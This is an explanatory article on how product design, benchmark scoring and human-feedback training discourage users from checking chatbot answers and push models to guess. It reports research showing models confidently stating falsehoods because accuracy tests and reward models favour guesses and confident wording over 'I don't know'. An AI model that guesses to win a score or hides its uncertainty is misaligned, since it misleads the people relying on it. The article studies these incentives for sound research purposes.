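# Product incentives and interface design that discourage users from checking language model answers

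## What a user sees, and what checking costs

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Such models power OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows above its search results. People now ask these products questions they used to type into a search engine. Google announced in *A new era for AI Search* (2026) that AI Mode, its conversational version of search, had passed one billion monthly users within a year of its debut.

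Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence. These are called *hallucinations*, and users have to check answers to avoid acting on them. Whether users check depends partly on how companies train and test their models and what they show on the screen around the answers.

### Where an answer comes from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how companies build these models in stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections whenever the model makes a mistake. In post-training, they shape the model for use, often by rewarding the outputs that people prefer. The company then joins the model to a chat window, content filters and web access, so it can change what a user sees in a product such as ChatGPT without changing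 the underlying model, such as GPT-5.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that a model learns to produce fluent language in pre-training from examples that aren't labelled true or false. Spelling follows consistent patterns, so spelling mistakes disappear as models grow. Mistakes about arbitrary facts that rarely appear in the training text don't disappear in the same way, because the facts don't follow a pattern. OpenAI compares these facts to pets' birthdays. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs using millions of photographs, but it can't learn to tell a pet's birthday from its photograph. When the company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, it confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. Later training could in principle teach a model to admit when it doesn't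 know, but the usual tests reward guessing.

The prose therefore reads smoothly whether or not the fact in it is right, so fluency can't help a reader tell true claims from false ones. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, point out that polished writing used to be an imperfect sign of competence because it took education and editorial labour, whereas generated text costs next to nothing. In their experiment with 81 participants, readers who had no other cue gave fluent fabrications an average score of 6.28 and true summaries 5.78, a gap that chance could easily produce. The result gives no sign that readers could tell the two apart, though a sample of that size could miss a modest ability to do so.

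How directly an answer addresses the question is also a poor guide to whether it is correct. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared the two for each model's answers to legal questions. Across individual answers the correlation was 0.08, close to zero. Across models it was negative, and some of the models with the most on-topic answers were among the least accurate. Lay readers can quickly tell whether an answer is fluent and whether it is on topic, but they can't tell from either quality whether it is correct.

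Suppose a user asks a chatbot when her town's recycling centre closes on Saturday. Without web search, the model answers from patterns it learned in training, which are unreliable for rare facts such as the opening hours of one small site. With search, the product typically rewrites her question into one or more queries, sends them to a search provider and may follow up with narrower ones, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. The model then uses the results to write an answer, which may include *citations*, links shown as the source of a claim.

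The model now has a text to work from and the woman has a source to open, but she still has no guarantee that the answer is right. OpenAI warns on the same help page that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open a cited source to check that it supports the answer. On another help page, *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, it warns more bluntly about tone, writing that "Confidence isn't reliability".

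### One answer in place of ten documents

If she had used an ordinary search engine, she might have seen the council's page, a map listing and a post on a local forum, each labelled with its source. If the council's page gave the closing time as 1 p.m. and the map gave it as 5 p.m., she could have seen that they disagreed. The chatbot gives her a single sentence saying that the centre closes at 5 p.m. on Saturdays, which hides any conflict among the sources.

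*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp et al., 2025) describes a shift from a ranked list of independent pages to a single coherent response, and finds that the response can vary from one run to the next. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) stresses that merging sources into one response determines which information reaches the user, how it is framed and which sources are credited. Two people who ask different systems the same question may receive quite different answers without any way to notice.

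*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that more than 97% of clicks fall on the first page of search results, which suggests that few search users look further. But people choosing among ten links can see that there are ten, and they compare them a little in order to choose. With a synthesized answer, users have to compare sources as a separate task, after the question already seems settled.

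People can see language model answers without choosing to use a chatbot. Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 queries through Google in December 2025. For the 5,000 that best represented real users' searches, an AI Overview appeared above the ordinary results 51.5% of the time. An Overview also appeared for 86.2% of a set of natural questions, compared with 76.5% when the researchers reduced the same questions to keywords. Users can remove the summary by adding "-AI" to a query or switching to the "Web" tab, but only for that search.

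The ordinary results still appear below the overview, but they are mostly different documents from the overview's sources. Of all the sources that either one returned, an average of only 18% appeared in both. Users who scroll down therefore get a useful and fairly independent second opinion, but learn little about whether the overview represented its own sources accurately. They also have to scroll further on some searches. In August 2026, Kerns reported in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* that some desktop searches now show a fully expanded overview and a box for follow-up questions above the links to websites.

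### Trust, reliance and checking

The recycling centre in fact closes at 1 p.m. Researchers measure what the woman believes about the chatbot's answer separately from what she does with it. *Trust* is her belief that the answer, or the system, is accurate, and studies usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is acting on the answer or adopting it, which shows in her behaviour. Biswas and Lin (2026) make the same distinction between an attitude and a choice in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*. Trust and reliance often diverge. For example, she may doubt the closing time the chatbot gave and go anyway, because the centre is on her way to somewhere else.

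If she turns up at three o'clock and finds the gate locked, that is *overreliance*, because she adopted a wrong answer. *Underreliance* is the opposite error, rejecting a right answer. She would have made it if the centre had been open until five and she had stayed at home because she distrusts chatbots. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reserves "appropriate reliance" for accepting what is correct and correcting what is not. These terms describe outcomes, so a person can overrely even after making a sensible decision.

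*Checking* means seeking evidence for an answer. A user who is told a time, for example, could open the cited page, search elsewhere or ask the chatbot where the time came from. Asking the chatbot is the weakest check because, as Biswas and Lin observe, it can send the user back to the system that generated the claim. They distinguish checking from challenging, in which the user disputes the answer or offers a correction ("the council's page has 1 p.m.").

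The chatbot might also have given no time at all. *Abstention* is declining to answer because the answer is uncertain, for example with "I don't know the Saturday hours". *Refusal* is broader and covers declining for any reason, including a company policy that forbids the topic. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. If a system labels a thousand answers "90% sure" and about nine hundred are correct, it is well calibrated at that level, even though about a hundred answers are wrong.

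### When a check pays

A check takes time, and most answers that people check will turn out to have been fine. It is worth making when

**believed chance of error × loss from acting on the error > cost of the check.**

Suppose, for illustration, that a wasted trip on Saturday would take the woman 30 minutes and looking up the council's page would take 2. After months of using the chatbot, mostly for recipes and spelling, she believes it is wrong 2% of the time. Her expected loss from not checking is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 minutes, less than the 2 minutes a check takes, so she does not check. But if the chatbot is actually wrong 20% of the time about the opening hours of small local sites, her expected loss is 0.20 × 30 = 6 minutes, three times as long as the check takes, and she should have checked.

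Her reasoning was sound, but her estimate of the chatbot's error rate was wrong. She had understandably based it on the chatbot's record on other kinds of question. Her break-even point is 2 ÷ 30, or about 6.7%, so she would check the council's page if she thought the error rate was 7%, but would drive without checking if she thought it was 6%.

That sharp switch also appears in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a formal model of a worker who can hand a task to an AI system and then choose how hard to verify the result. Small changes in the worker's or the system's ability can abruptly change the worker's best choice from verifying the result to using it unverified. In this model, more effort spent checking catches more errors, with diminishing returns, whereas the simple inequality assumes that a check always works. If the council's page is so out of date that it would expose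 only three errors in ten, the 6 minutes at stake shrink to 1.8, which is less time than the check takes.

People seem to rely less on wrong AI answers when checking is easier or better rewarded. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Adding an explanation to the AI's suggestion did not reduce overreliance in easy mazes, but it did in hard ones, where the explanation saved real effort compared with solving the maze alone. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced overreliance further, and so did higher pay for correct answers. The researchers conclude that overreliance is largely a strategic choice rather than a fixed defect of human thinking. A maze is easier to check than a fact, though, because everything needed to verify the path is already in view, while verifying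 a fact usually means looking elsewhere.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI chatbots for *When Should I Trust This?*, and 38.9% gave an important or high-stakes subject as a reason for double-checking answers.

The loss depends mostly on the user's own circumstances. A product has more influence over the other two terms, so it can discourage checking in two ways.

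What a user sees can make an error seem less likely. Biswas and Lin give the example of an assistant that answers a question about a deadline with "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday", but doesn't show the notice. The phrase makes the claim sound more reliable without giving the user anything to inspect. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed, a 23-year-old woman, took a display of high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

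An interface can also discourage checking by making it more work. The same interviewee described generally clicking on sources, but probably not when in a rush, because of the extra work. Suppose the woman in the recycling centre example correctly believes there is a 20% chance that the answer is wrong, but has no link, so finding the right page takes her 7 minutes. Her expected loss from not checking is still 6 minutes, so she is right not to check. A shorter route to the evidence would change her decision, but a warning about hallucinations would not, because she already knows the risk.

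The believed error rate also depends on past checking. A user who never checks discovers only the errors that cause problems, and may never notice a wrong date in a conversation about history, so they can keep believing the rate is 2% through a long run of mistakes. Other people's habits may matter as well. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulated a population whose members respond to one another's use of AI. Checking collapsed when members could see others using answers unverified, but spread to nearly everyone when they could clearly see others verifying. Making checks easier did not by itself reverse the collapse in that comparison, although interfaces that kept verification both easy and visible prevented it in the settings tested. The simulation assumes a fixed network and an AI of constant quality, and nobody has yet fitted it to records of real use,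 so it is better evidence that such feedback could occur than that it does.

Not checking can still be reasonable. Suppose the woman asks a hundred questions like the one about the recycling centre, with the same invented times. Checking them all takes 200 minutes. If the true error rate is 2%, the checks save her about 60 minutes of wasted driving, so she would do better to trust the chatbot and accept two wasted trips. If it is 20%, the checks save her about 600 minutes, so checking is worthwhile.

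## Test scores that reward a guess over "I don't know"

A chatbot that said "I don't know" when it was unsure of a place's Saturday hours would seldom send anyone there when it was closed. In September 2025 OpenAI said such answers are rare partly because of how developers test their models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the full argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that pre-training leaves a model with gaps that it fills by guessing, and that the most popular tests then give higher scores to models that keep guessing. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI.

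### Facts that appear only once

A model can't work out a person's birthday from patterns, so it can learn the date only from training text that states it. Einstein's birthday appears many times in that text, while a private person's may appear once, in an obituary, or never.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how much is missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the birthdays in a collection of text turn up only once, a further batch of text would probably contain many birthdays that the first batch lacked. The share of facts that appear once is therefore a guide to the share that the model will face without ever having had the answer. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that, at least roughly,

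**rate of false answers after pre-training ≥ share of training facts that appear exactly once.**

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has only been pre-trained should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

Pre-training rewards a model for matching its examples, including how often they give an answer and how often they decline. Where the examples usually give a date, a model that matches them well usually gives one too, even for someone whose birthday the text never mentions. A model that said "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would imitate the text very poorly. Removing every error from the training text would not stop this guessing, and neither would adding plenty of examples of people saying "I don't know".

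The researchers derive their results from a more general theorem, which links writing true statements to recognising them. Recognition is tested by sorting a set of statements, half of them true and half random errors, into true and false using the probability that the model assigns to each one. The model generates errors at least about twice as often as this sorting fails. Sorting works well for spelling but badly for an unfamiliar birthday, because 364 wrong dates look just as plausible as the right one.

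Some hallucinations have other causes. Most academic titles appear more than once, on web pages, in CVs and in reference lists, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suspect that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Models have also miscounted the letters in words because they process text in chunks rather than letter by letter.

The theorem applies to a model that has only been pre-trained. Developers can later train it to abstain, and a web search can supply the missing fact, so the theorem can't explain why finished products still guess. Kalai and colleagues look for an explanation in the tests used to score models.

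### What a guess is worth

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. The usual rule is accuracy, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a probability *p* of guessing right, a guess earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. For example, naming a random date for an unknown birthday has about a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point.

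Now suppose the examiner subtracts *L* points for each wrong answer. A guess gains 1 point with probability *p* and loses *L* points with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it earns

**p − L(1 − p).**

Abstaining still earns 0. The guess pays only when p − L(1 − p) is above zero, which rearranges to p(1 + L) > L, or

**p > t, where t = L / (1 + L).**

If a model is 30% likely to be right and wrong answers carry no penalty, a guess is worth 0.3 points on average. With a 3-point penalty, the guess is worth 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8 points, and the model should abstain unless it is more than 75% likely to be right. A 1-point penalty puts the threshold at 50%, and a 9-point penalty puts it at 90%. An examiner who dislikes negative marks can get the same behaviour by awarding points for abstention. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, the threshold is again 75%.

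The right penalty depends on what the answer is for. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. In the earlier recycling example, the penalty can be calculated. If the chatbot says it doesn't know, the woman spends 2 minutes looking up the council's page. A right answer saves her those 2 minutes, while a wrong one leads to a 30-minute trip, which is 28 minutes worse than looking it up. An error is therefore 14 times as bad as a right answer is good, so *L* is 14 and the threshold *t* is 14/15, or about 93%, whereas an accuracy test sets the threshold at zero. The 93% threshold matches her earlier break-even point, which was to check whenever the chance of error is above 6.7%.

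### What the popular tests pay for

Some school examinations have long penalized wrong answers. In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four leaderboards to see whether the best-known tests of language models do the same. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The nine included multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics, a programming test called SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

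The tenth, WildBench, gave a little credit for "I don't know". It uses language models to score responses to real users' chats out of ten. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

The survey's result matters most for tests of knowledge, where a model can sensibly decline to answer. Abstaining has no obvious place in a test of whether a program works, or of whether a model can write 300 words without a comma, so the lack of credit for it there is little evidence of how a model will handle questions about birthdays. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration, but Kalai and colleagues explain why that is no substitute for giving credit for abstaining. A model could answer every question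 wrongly and still be perfectly calibrated if it labelled each answer 0% confident.

A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much accuracy can hide. The researchers ran both on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, and got these results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it gives about 12 extra wrong answers for each extra right one. A penalty of only 0.09 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. The figures OpenAI had published in 2025 were somewhat different but showed the same pattern, with o4-mini getting 24% right and 75% wrong, compared with 22% and 26% for GPT-5-mini.

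Google DeepMind found a similar contrast with its FACTS benchmark. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* reports that GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions that tested internal knowledge, while the older o3 declined 1.9%. GPT-5 got 64.3% of the questions it attempted right, and o3 got 58.2%. Across all the questions, however, o3 got roughly 57% right and GPT-5 roughly 56%.

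Adding another hallucination test would change little, according to the OpenAI preprint that preceded the journal article. Its example is two models with the same knowledge, one of which admits when it is unsure while the other always guesses. The guesser scores higher on every test that counts only right answers, so a developer who ranks models by their average across dozens of tests will still prefer it. The researchers therefore want to change how the main tests are scored.

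Their argument also depends on developers acting on the scores. Kalai and colleagues write that developers effectively optimise for them when choosing data, model designs and training methods, but they do not measure how often scores decided those choices. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI changed some of the figures it had published for the launch of its GPT-6 Astra model, including one from an internal hallucination benchmark. According to a disclaimer, each score was the best the model achieved at any effort setting. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said that re-running tests under different conditions helps with marketing. This is good evidence that companies care about scores at a launch, but much weaker evidence that the scores made any particular model guess.

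### Telling the model what an error costs

A penalty that only the examiner knows about can't affect how a model answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an *open rubric*. A question might end with a note that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If there were no penalty, the note would instruct the model to make its best guess. A model could then do well by guessing when the rules favor it and abstaining when they don't, as students do.

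The researchers wanted to know whether this would make a method of reducing hallucinations more attractive to developers. In the simple method they chose, the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know". The method relies on guesses tending to vary, as they did when a chatbot gave three different titles for Kalai's dissertation.

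They tried it in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with four models that were leading at the time or had been recently. The table shows the effect of the check when the questions included no information about scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated by subtraction from the published scores, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
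|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per hundred questions. Most users would accept that trade if errors did them much harm. But wrong answers and abstentions count the same in an accuracy score, so the only change in the score is the 7-point loss, and a developer who went by accuracy would reject the check for all four models.

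Subtracting a point for each error reverses the result and makes the check worthwhile, even when the question doesn't mention the penalty. GPT-5's score rises from 0.05 to 0.28 with the check, and the other three models improve too. Stating the penalty also helps, because the models adjust to it. Without the check, stating a one-point penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

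Stating the scoring rule also helps when wrong answers carry no penalty. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of the questions right under the usual conditions and 46% when told to make its best guess. The same instruction did not measurably improve the scores of Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, presumably because they were already guessing. An ordinary accuracy test had therefore made Opus look further behind than it was. GPT-5-mini's score likewise rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, moving it ahead of o4-mini at 20.2%.

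Kalai and colleagues report that with open rubrics the agreement check beats a single answer for every model and every penalty they tried (0, 1, 3 and 9). Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so at 0 they replaced the check with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers. That step gained 1 or 2 percentage points. A developer could adopt the combined method without losing accuracy, but only because the stated rule determines which step the system uses.

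At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough. Clear instructions can't make up for a model's poor judgement of its own chances of being right, so developers would have to train models to judge them better. The experiment shows that such training would raise scores on an open-rubric test, but not that companies would do it. Whatever the scoring rule, the check also has the drawback of running the model three times for each question.

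The researchers also concede that open rubrics differ from ordinary use. The woman asking about the recycling centre doesn't say how sure the chatbot should be before it answers, so the product has to estimate the stakes. The researchers' scoring has no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 5 p.m.", which might help her more than "I don't know".

### Why some leading models guess far more than others

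If accuracy tests pushed every developer equally hard, leading models should guess at similar rates. They don't. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, measures guessing with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, which now has 3,000 open-answer questions. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, the "hallucination rate" is

**wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).**

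In other words, it is how often a model gives a wrong answer to the questions it fails to get right. These are the rates for four leading models in autumn 2026:

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The other figures date from October. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and the Google models at their high setting.

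A hallucination rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all answers are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, the two figures show how many questions a model gets right, gets wrong and declines to answer. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, with about 65 questions in 100 right and 17 wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54, with about 59 right and 5 wrong. Opus ranks above Carbon if only right answers count, but below it if each wrong answer loses a point. o4-mini, a much weaker model, showed the same pattern, though Opus's lead in accuracy surely comes partly from knowledge as well as lucky guesses.

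The spread in how often models guess shows that test scores do not force developers to release models that guess. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI compete on many of the same tests, and Google has released models that seldom guess. OpenAI's own claim about test scores is weaker, and it wrote in 2025 that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

Developers can also reduce a model's hallucination rate without losing accuracy. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Google made a similar change earlier. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 53%, when AA-Omniscience first appeared in November 2025, but a hallucination rate of 88%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini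 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, cut that rate by 38 percentage points and led Artificial Analysis's overall ranking.

These cases are compatible with the scoring argument, which compares guessing with abstaining for a model with a fixed amount of knowledge. A new model may know more than the old one, and the points it gains from knowing more can offset those it loses by abstaining. GPT-6 Astra might have scored even higher on accuracy if it had guessed as often as its predecessor.

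The tests have also changed since Kalai and colleagues surveyed them. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. By June 2026, the index gave 8% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 4% to avoiding hallucinations (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In October, those weights rose to 10% and 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Those small weights are enough to discourage most guesses on these questions. Suppose a model gets 59 questions in 100 right, gets 5 wrong and declines 36, which is close to Gemini 4 Carbon's record. One more guess would add about 0.08 points to its index score if right and subtract about 0.12 if wrong. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the answer is at least about 60% likely to be right, whereas a test that scored only accuracy would reward guessing at any probability. Artificial Analysis also has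 a stricter legal benchmark outside the index, which gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Both scoring rules are steps towards what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but neither is an open rubric unless the model is also told the rule.

Low hallucination rates may also help sell a model. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) made that point when Carbon took first place on the index, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. The new weights and the commercial appeal both encourage lower hallucination rates, so the figures don't show how much each affected Google's models.

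Something besides this index seems to influence OpenAI. GPT-6.2 Astra took second place in November with a hallucination rate of 59%. Cutting that to Carbon's 11% would have raised its index score by up to 2.4 points, more than the gap between Carbon and Opus, though Astra would have lost some of that gain by making fewer lucky guesses. OpenAI may have found the change hard to make or given more weight to other tests. It may also have had reasons that benchmarks don't measure, such as human raters preferring confident answers or a fear that users would leave a chatbot that often said "I don't know".

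## Human ratings that favour an answer over a refusal

Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. A person comparing two answers about when a town's recycling centre closes probably doesn't know the time and won't be driving there. If one answer gives a time and the other is "I don't know", the first looks more useful, and the rater is unaffected if it is wrong.

### How ratings change a model

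Developers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, describe its usual form. Developers first collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer people chose. They then train a *reward model*, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. Its training minimises

**loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)),**

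where R is the score and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d) turns a difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. That number is the predicted chance that people would choose the first answer. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73% and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. The loss is large when the rejected answer has the higher score, so training moves the scores towards agreement with the raters.

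In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers without anyone needing to read them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can also add other signals, such as the thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI used in its April 2025 update to ChatGPT.

This last stage can exaggerate the raters' preferences. Suppose they prefer a stated closing time to "I don't know" in 75 of 100 comparisons. The reward model would learn to score the stated time about 1.1 points higher. A language model trained only to raise its score would give a time whenever it could, rather than three times in four, because the stated time always scores higher. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model from its starting point, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. A reward model can also learn to favour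 surface features that happened to please raters, such as a larger number of citations.

### How reward models score doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues traced overconfident language to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2023 they compared three versions of GPT-3 from successive stages of training. The two earlier versions used hedges such as "I'm not sure" more often than emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain", but the version trained with RLHF used emphatic phrases more often than hedges.

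The researchers then tested an open reward model with questions about the capitals of countries. On average, it gave scores of 4.03 to plain openings such as "It's", 0.82 to emphatic ones and −1.86 to hedged ones. The openings stopped before naming a city, so the scores reflect only the wording.

The human choices behind the reward model's scores were much less lopsided. In four public datasets used to train the model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and emphatic phrases appeared in 2.95% and 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt, not in favour of emphatic certainty. Part of the difference may arise because people who hedge may also know less and write worse answers.

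The reward model scored plain wording 5.89 points higher than hedged wording, which by the formula above would predict that people choose the plain version more than 99% of the time. The scores and the human choices are for different texts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that reward modelling can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one.

Answers can sound confident without emphatic phrases. In another of the team's experiments, 25 people saw only the opening words of answers to hard questions about capitals and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. Training that only removes hedges therefore leaves answers that readers take as confident.

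Hedged answers can also be worse answers, so Leng and colleagues tested the effect of stated confidence alone. They made two copies of each answer and added a random confidence score to each copy, between 7 and 10 for one and between 0 and 3 for the other. Reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, even when people had rejected the answer. When asked to rate their own confidence, language models trained on human preferences gave mostly high ratings, while earlier versions of the same models used more of the scale.

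One of their remedies changes the reward during training. It first scores the answer without its confidence statement, then adjusts the score:

**adjusted reward = r + 2(r − a)(s − 0.5),**

where *r* is the answer's score, *a* is a running average of recent scores and *s* is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1 and a poor answer scores 0. If the model states 90% confidence, the reward is 0 + 2 × (−1) × 0.4 = −0.8. If it states 10%, the reward is +0.8. For an answer that scores above the average, high confidence earns more.

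A second remedy retrains the reward model to score chosen answers higher when they express high confidence, and rejected answers higher when they express low confidence. On school mathematics problems, it cut one language model's calibration error by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. Both remedies still rely on ratings to judge whether an answer is good, so they would reward a confidently stated falsehood if raters liked it.

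Newer reward models show the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models: the one that Zhou and colleagues had used and four newer ones at or near the top of a public ranking. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five models scored wrong answers higher without this hedge than with it. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

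The oldest of the five reward models favoured long answers. The developers of several newer ones curated the training data to remove that preference, and those models penalised length instead. The bias against hedged wording also seems fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues identified a pattern in the reward models' internal activity that separated hedged from direct wording, and subtracted it. The corrected models then tended to score direct wording higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where they had ranked them wrongly. The tests covered only open reward models, so it is unclear whether the private ones behind products such as ChatGPT share the bias or have had a similar correction.

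Replacing human raters with a program doesn't solve the problem by itself. Developers also train models on problems with checkable solutions, where a program marks each answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out that the standard version of this training gives no more credit for abstaining than for a wrong answer, just as accuracy tests do. Its researchers told 11 leading models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. The models almost never abstained on questions in mathematics, medicine and science, even as the penalty rose from 1 to 100. Kalai and colleagues later saw more abstention under stated penalties, but they used short factual questions.

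### Satisfied with an answer they half believe

Unlike these tests, Nahar, Lee and colleagues' *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) had people rate both false answers and honest refusals in the same sitting. In February 2026 the researchers recruited 599 American adults online, who each rated 18 responses to general questions, such as whether tap water is safe to drink. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the responses in advance. The researchers checked the true answers against a reference and had the models write false versions by changing important details while keeping the text believable. Each response appeared letter by letter, as if a chatbot were typing it.

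The researchers divided the participants into five groups of about 120. One group saw nine true answers, nine false ones and no refusals. Two groups each saw eight true answers, eight false ones and two refusals, a refusal rate of 11%. The other two each saw seven true answers, seven false ones and four refusals, a rate of 22%. At each rate, one group saw only the sentence "I'm unable to answer that question" or a near-identical version. The other was also told that the system had found too little relevant information or had found conflicting information. Only the explained refusals were clearly abstentions, since the short ones gave no reason.

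Participants rated their satisfaction with every response from 1 to 5. They also rated the accuracy of the true and false answers on a scale from 1 to 5. These were the averages:

| Group | Satisfaction, true answers | Satisfaction, false answers | Satisfaction, refusals | Perceived accuracy, true answers | Perceived accuracy, false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.98 | 3.06 |
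| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 |
| Two refusals, with reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 |
| Four refusals, with reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 |

Participants rated false answers 1.08 to 1.79 points higher than refusals, although they could tell to some extent that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. Nahar and colleagues conclude that satisfaction and perceived accuracy are separate judgements. They warn that training on satisfaction could teach a model to guess, but they didn't train a model on the ratings to test this.

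The result also doesn't show that people prefer answers they know to be false. Participants rated the accuracy of false answers at about 3.1 on average, just above the middle of the scale, so on average they half believed them. Participants also didn't have to act on an answer and face the consequences if it was wrong.

Giving a reason for refusing raised satisfaction with refusals by 0.68 points when there were two refusals, but by only 0.18 points when there were four, an increase that could be chance. Even with two refusals, an explained refusal scored more than a point below a false answer. Across all 18 responses, average satisfaction was 3.21 in the group with two explained refusals and 3.38 in the group with none, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

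In that comparison, the two refusals had replaced one true answer and one false one. A better system would refuse only when it was about to be wrong, but users would still be less satisfied with it than with one that always answered. Suppose a developer replaces two of nine false answers with explained refusals and keeps the nine true ones. Based on the figures in the table, average satisfaction would fall by about 2 × (2.99 − 1.91) ÷ 18 = 0.12 points, even though the system makes two fewer mistakes.

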